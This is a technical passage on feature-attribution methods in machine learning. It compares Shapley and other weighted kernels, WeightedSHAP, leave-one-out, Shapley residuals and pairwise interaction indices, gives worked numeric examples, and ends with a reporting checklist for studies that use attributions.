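When a model multiplies three mean-zero features with values 10, 3 and 1, its prediction is 30, and every efficient symmetric kernel assigns each feature an attribution of 10. Yet raising only the first feature by one would increase the prediction to 33, while raising only the third by one would double it to 60.

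Adding a fourth feature that plays no part in the product makes the kernels disagree. ES then gives 7.5 to all four features, while ENSC gives 15 to each of the three factors and −15 to the added feature. Every kernel still gives equal shares to the factors with values of 10 and 1, because the game has the same value for every coalition that is missing at least one factor and so contains no information about which factor is larger.

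Another of their examples has one feature, x, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model is 2 − (x − 1)². The average prediction is 0 and the prediction at x = 1 is 2, so efficiency alone forces a share of 2. Someone whose x is above average and has a positive share might try to raise it further, but the prediction is already at its maximum. The model is trivially additive, so the objection concerns what people read into attributions in general.

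Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, develop the criticism of additivity further. They score a ranking by its inclusion AUC, which they compute by adding features from the largest share to the smallest and summing v(S) over the resulting sets. They construct two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking gets the best possible score, although the Shapley ranking for their sum gets the worst possible score.

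They attribute such failures to the many changes to a game that leave its Shapley values the same. With ten features, a game has 1,023 values besides the baseline, which the Shapley value reduces to 10 numbers, so a 1,013-dimensional space of changes has no effect on the result. Every other linear kernel rule has an equally large space of changes that don't affect its result. This is therefore a reason to use a method outside this family, or to report more than one number per feature.

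Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude, more moderately, that the usual axioms concern only how a rule summarises the game and can't justify the value function that defines the game. With conditional averages, for example, a feature the model ignores may not be null in the game, and then the Shapley kernel's guarantee doesn't apply to it. They regard efficiency as the essential axiom because it ties the shares to the quantity being explained.

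So the null-feature argument is still a reason to prefer the Shapley kernel to other efficient symmetric kernels, but it doesn't show that the resulting shares answer the user's question.

### Staying close to the case

In a 2024 paper, Hiraki and colleagues proposed kernels whose weights rise with coalition size, and appealed to LIME's idea of locality to justify them. They reported no experiments and called the size of the differences on real data "an empirical question of great importance".

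Such kernels fit better near the case. For the flat with three features, the Shapley values are off by 25 dollars on each of two pairs and exact on the third, for a total squared error of 1,250. ENSC, the most local of the efficient rules, is off by 16.67 dollars on all three pairs, for a total squared error of 833.

The cost falls on features outside the interactions. One might hope to find a rising curve that avoids this, but none exists. Subtracting the scaling condition from twice the sum for β_2 and pairing each size s with n − s gives

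2β_2 − 1 = Σ [π(s) − π(n−s)] · [C(n−3, s−2) − C(n−3, s−1)], summed over s > n/2

If the weights rise with s, the first bracket is positive in every term. The second is also positive in every term, because binomial coefficients fall beyond the middle. Therefore, for every strictly rising kernel with at least three features, β_2 is greater than 1/2 and features outside a positive pairwise interaction lose part of their share.

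Locality and efficiency are difficult to combine. The empty coalition is farthest from the case, so a local kernel should give it the least weight. But fixing the intercept at v(∅) forces the regression to fit that coalition exactly, which amounts to giving it infinite weight, while the coalitions between it and the case get little weight.

Anyone who wants a local explanation can drop efficiency and let the intercept vary. For the flat, leave-one-out fits all three pairs exactly and credits the balcony with what it adds to the other features, but the shares no longer sum to 490 dollars. LIME's attributions approach those of leave-one-out as its kernel narrows, and experiments in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) confirm this for the default kernel in LIME's software. But leave-one-out gives two features zero if either alone is enough for the prediction, which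 is why Štrumbelj and Kononenko rejected it.

### Learning the weights from data

One can also choose the weights by how well the resulting ranking performs at a task. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, begin with the average marginal contribution of feature i to coalitions of size j − 1, which they call Δ_j(x_i). The Shapley value is the plain average of Δ_1 to Δ_n. WeightedSHAP replaces it with

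φ_i = w_1Δ_1(x_i) + ... + w_nΔ_n(x_i)

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A program tries a list of candidate weightings and keeps the one that scores best on a measure the user supplies.

These weights correspond to a kernel. Taking the difference between the shares of two features and collecting terms, as in the derivation of the closed form, gives the scaled weights

π(s) = w_s / C(n−1, s−1) + w_(s+1) / C(n−1, s)

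Setting w_1 = 1 gives the single-feature kernel, setting w_n = 1 gives the kernel for coalitions that lack one feature, and equal weights give the Shapley kernel. The efficient regression with kernel π adds the same constant to every WeightedSHAP share. Without it, the WeightedSHAP shares generally don't add up to the prediction minus the baseline, but null features always get zero.

Kwon and Zou evaluate a ranking by revealing features in order of the absolute size of their shares. After each step, they record the distance between the full prediction and the average prediction given the features revealed so far. The sum of these distances is the prediction recovery error, which is lower for better rankings.

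They show that the Shapley value can rank features wrongly by this measure even for a linear model. Take f = 1.5x1 + x2, with standard normal features that have a correlation of 0.6, and the case (1, −2), where the prediction is −0.5. The conditional Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so feature 2 ranks first. But knowing feature 1 alone gives an expected prediction of 2.1, which is 2.6 from the actual prediction, while knowing feature 2 alone gives −3.8, which is 3.3 away.

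The game isn't additive even though the model is, because Kwon and Zou use conditional averages and the features are correlated. With interventional averages, every kernel would give feature 1 an attribution of 1.5 and feature 2 an attribution of −2. Feature 2 would again rank first, this time correctly, because the recovery errors would be 2 for feature 1 and 1.5 for feature 2.

With two features there is only one efficient symmetric kernel, so this example can't favour another. It does favour leave-one-out, but by construction. The error left after revealing one feature is exactly the leave-one-out contribution of the other, so revealing the feature with the larger leave-one-out contribution is always optimal.

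With 100 features, all correlated at 0.6, leave-one-out still had a lower average recovery error than the Shapley value (1.49 against 1.65), but it was harder to estimate from samples. WeightedSHAP reached an error of 0.77 by choosing a weighting that balanced the two problems.

Kwon and Zou then tested gradient-boosted trees on four regression and four classification datasets, with 13 candidate weightings. WeightedSHAP had a lower recovery error than the Shapley value throughout. This was almost guaranteed, because the Shapley weighting was among the candidates and the weighting was selected by this same measure. The results for predicting the actual outcomes are more informative. On a dataset about aircraft wings, the top ten features in the WeightedSHAP ranking gave a mean squared error of 0.53, lower than the Shapley ranking gave with any number of features. Since all rankings give the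 same error once every feature is known, those ten features must have predicted better than the full set. A ranking can therefore score well partly by leaving out unhelpful features, which is a different goal from describing how the model used all of them.

Later work has not settled which kernel is better. In *FW-Shapley*, Panda (2025) trained a model to estimate weighted Shapley values directly and reported that it improved inclusion AUC by an average of 27% over FastSHAP, a similar estimator for ordinary Shapley values. The two methods differ in both their weights and their estimators, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kernel.

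Li and colleagues computed their linear rules exactly, which removes that problem. They explained small ensembles of trees on 12 datasets and compared the Banzhaf value with the best of ten weightings from the WeightedSHAP experiments. The Banzhaf value scored higher on eight datasets. One of the ten weightings was Shapley's own, so the Banzhaf value also beat the Shapley value on at least those eight. The efficient uniform kernel produces the same ranking as the Banzhaf value, so it gets the same score. Most of the margins were small. On one dataset the scores were 10.32 and 10.28, and the largest relative gap was 1.85 against 1.44.

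Changing the loss made more difference than changing the weights. Li and colleagues also fitted additive games by minimising either a higher power of the errors, such as the fifth, or the largest error. At least one of these nonlinear methods outperformed all the linear ones on 10 of the 12 datasets, but no method was best on every dataset. On an additive game, all these methods would return the same shares as the kernels.

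These results are a good reason to try several weightings and check them on new data when the goal is a short list of features that predicts well. They are much less useful for deciding how to divide a single prediction among the features, because the best weighting depends on the dataset and the score.

### What does a cheaper rule save?

For 20 features, computing exact Shapley values requires 1,048,576 values of the game, compared with 22 for ES or ENSC and at most 42 for ESENSC. The difference matters most when each value takes a lot of computation, such as when it requires retraining the model.

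But few people compute Shapley values from all coalitions. TreeSHAP calculates them quickly for tree ensembles, and sampling works for any model. Sampling one order of arrival and its reverse requires 2n coalition values, about as many as ESENSC, and both methods give exact Shapley values if features interact only in pairs.

ESENSC and a pair of opposite orders make different errors when more than two features interact. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 have an interaction of 12, as before, and feature 4 adds 1 to every coalition it joins. The Shapley values are (4, 4, 4, 1). ESENSC returns (4.5, 4.5, 4.5, −0.5), while the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and its reverse give (6, 0, 6, 1) on average. The two orders are further off for the interacting features but exact for feature 4. Averaging over more orders would bring the other three shares to 4 as well, whereas the error of ESENSC is permanent.

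ESENSC gives the same answer every time, which may be worth a small bias to users who need reproducible shares from very few evaluations. It was close to the exact Shapley values on the trained models where Hiraki and colleagues tested it. The argument is weaker for ES or ENSC alone, which already differ from the Shapley value when features interact in pairs, and it doesn't apply to kernels that use every coalition size.

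### Reporting interactions as well as shares

Shapley residuals leave the Shapley values unchanged and measure what those values miss. The four researchers who criticised the Shapley axioms in 2020 proposed the residuals a year later. For each feature, one lists its marginal contribution to every coalition, then fits a game in which, as closely as possible, adding that feature changes the value by the listed amount and adding any other feature changes nothing. The fitted game's total gain from no features to all features is the feature's Shapley value, and the remaining mismatch is its residual.

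For the flat with three features, the balcony always contributes 40 dollars, so a game can match its list of marginal contributions exactly and the residual is zero. Area contributes 250 or 300 dollars, depending on whether location is known. No game can match these contributions without its value also changing when location is added, which leaves a mismatch of 12.50 dollars on each of eight steps between coalitions. The residual is 6.4% of the size of the original list for area and 10% for location.

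A residual is zero exactly when a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition. If all residuals are zero, the game is additive and the kernels agree. A large residual indicates that one number describes the feature poorly, but doesn't show which other features it interacts with.

Interaction indices do show this, by giving shares to groups of features as well. The basic quantity for a pair is the joint effect beyond the two separate effects, given that the features in T are already known:

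Δ_ij(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

An index averages Δ over the coalitions T. For the flat, Δ for area and location is 50 dollars whether or not the balcony is known, so every such average is 50 dollars.

Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg introduced n-Shapley values in 2022. The n is the size of the largest group that gets a share, not the number of features, so Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) call them k-Shapley values in their software, *shapiq*. With k = 2, each pair gets the Shapley-weighted average of Δ, and each feature gets its Shapley value minus half the total share of its pairs. If the game has no interactions beyond pairs, this leaves the feature's solo gain. For the flat, the result is 250, 150 and 40 dollars for the features and 50 dollars for the pair of area and location.

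More generally, k-Shapley values recover every term of a model whose interactions involve at most k features, just as ordinary attributions recover an additive model. With interventional averages, the interaction shares then describe terms the model contains, and the balcony's attribution is still 40 dollars.

### Stopping at pairs brings back the choice of weights

When a model has larger interactions than the explanation allows, an index has to divide them among smaller groups. Muschalik and colleagues include several ways of doing this. The Shapley Taylor index keeps the solo gains and moves all larger interactions to groups of the maximum size. The Faithful Shapley index comes from Tsai and colleagues' regression, which adds columns for groups and uses the Shapley weights.

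Suppose four features have a single interaction of 12 that involves all of them, and the explanation stops at pairs:

| Index | Each of 4 features | Each of 6 pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shapley values | −3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shapley Taylor | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Faithful Shapley | −2.4 | 3.6 | 12 |

Every efficient symmetric kernel would give each feature 3 in this game, so the kernels disagree only after we move from single features to pairs. The shares for pairs also make it look as if features interact two at a time, although no pair has any effect by itself.

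The three indices agree at both extremes of k. When k = 1, they all reduce to the Shapley value. When k equals the number of features, n, they all return the interaction terms d_T, which here are 12 for the full group and zero for everything else. Each d_T comes from the game by subtraction, without any weighting, but the explanation can then contain up to 2^n − 1 numbers.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives one formula for a broad class of indices. Each index is a weighted sum of Δ, with its own weights for each coalition size. Choosing between a Shapley and a Banzhaf interaction is therefore the same kind of decision as choosing between the two kernels for single features.

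Computing these indices has become much easier. Thies and colleagues fit an ensemble of trees to a sample of coalitions and calculate the trees' interactions exactly. Across 54 datasets, some with thousands of features, their method had lower errors than the best earlier methods. They can also estimate and correct for the difference between the trees and the original game. This correction improved estimates of pairwise interactions when there were few features, but it sometimes worsened estimates for larger groups, because the possible sampling error grows with group size.

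For a model with strong pairwise interactions and few interactions among three or more features, reporting the pairwise interactions is better than debating how to divide them among single features. A reader can handle a few large pairwise interactions, but a model with 30 features has 435 pairs, so some selection is needed. For interactions among more features, it helps to report how much of the game the chosen order leaves unexplained.

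### What should authors disclose?

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. They present it as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. Several items cover choices that can make kernels disagree on the same model:

| What to report | Why it matters for the kernels |
|---|---|
| The exact output explained, such as a probability or log-odds | A model may be additive on only one scale |
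| What counts as a feature, and any grouping | A product can be an interaction or a column of its own |
| The reference data and the value function | Correlation creates interactions under conditional averages |
| The coalition strategy and the number of samples | Samples can distort shares when features interact |
| The axioms that the method satisfies and violates | Most efficient kernels give shares to null features |

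The remaining items are random seeds and uncertainty estimates, a check that the attributions depend on what the model has learned, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

The kernel has no item of its own and appears only as an example under coalition strategy, where authors might mention "KernelSHAP weighting". Listing the axioms doesn't identify the kernel either. ES and ENSC are both efficient, linear and symmetric, and both violate the null-feature axiom, yet their shares can differ widely. Authors who use anything other than the Shapley kernel therefore need to state the weights and whether they impose efficiency.

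When attributions conflict, Sarpong and Commey also suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error of each against a run with a larger budget. They suggest reporting that the methods themselves disagree only if all of these match.
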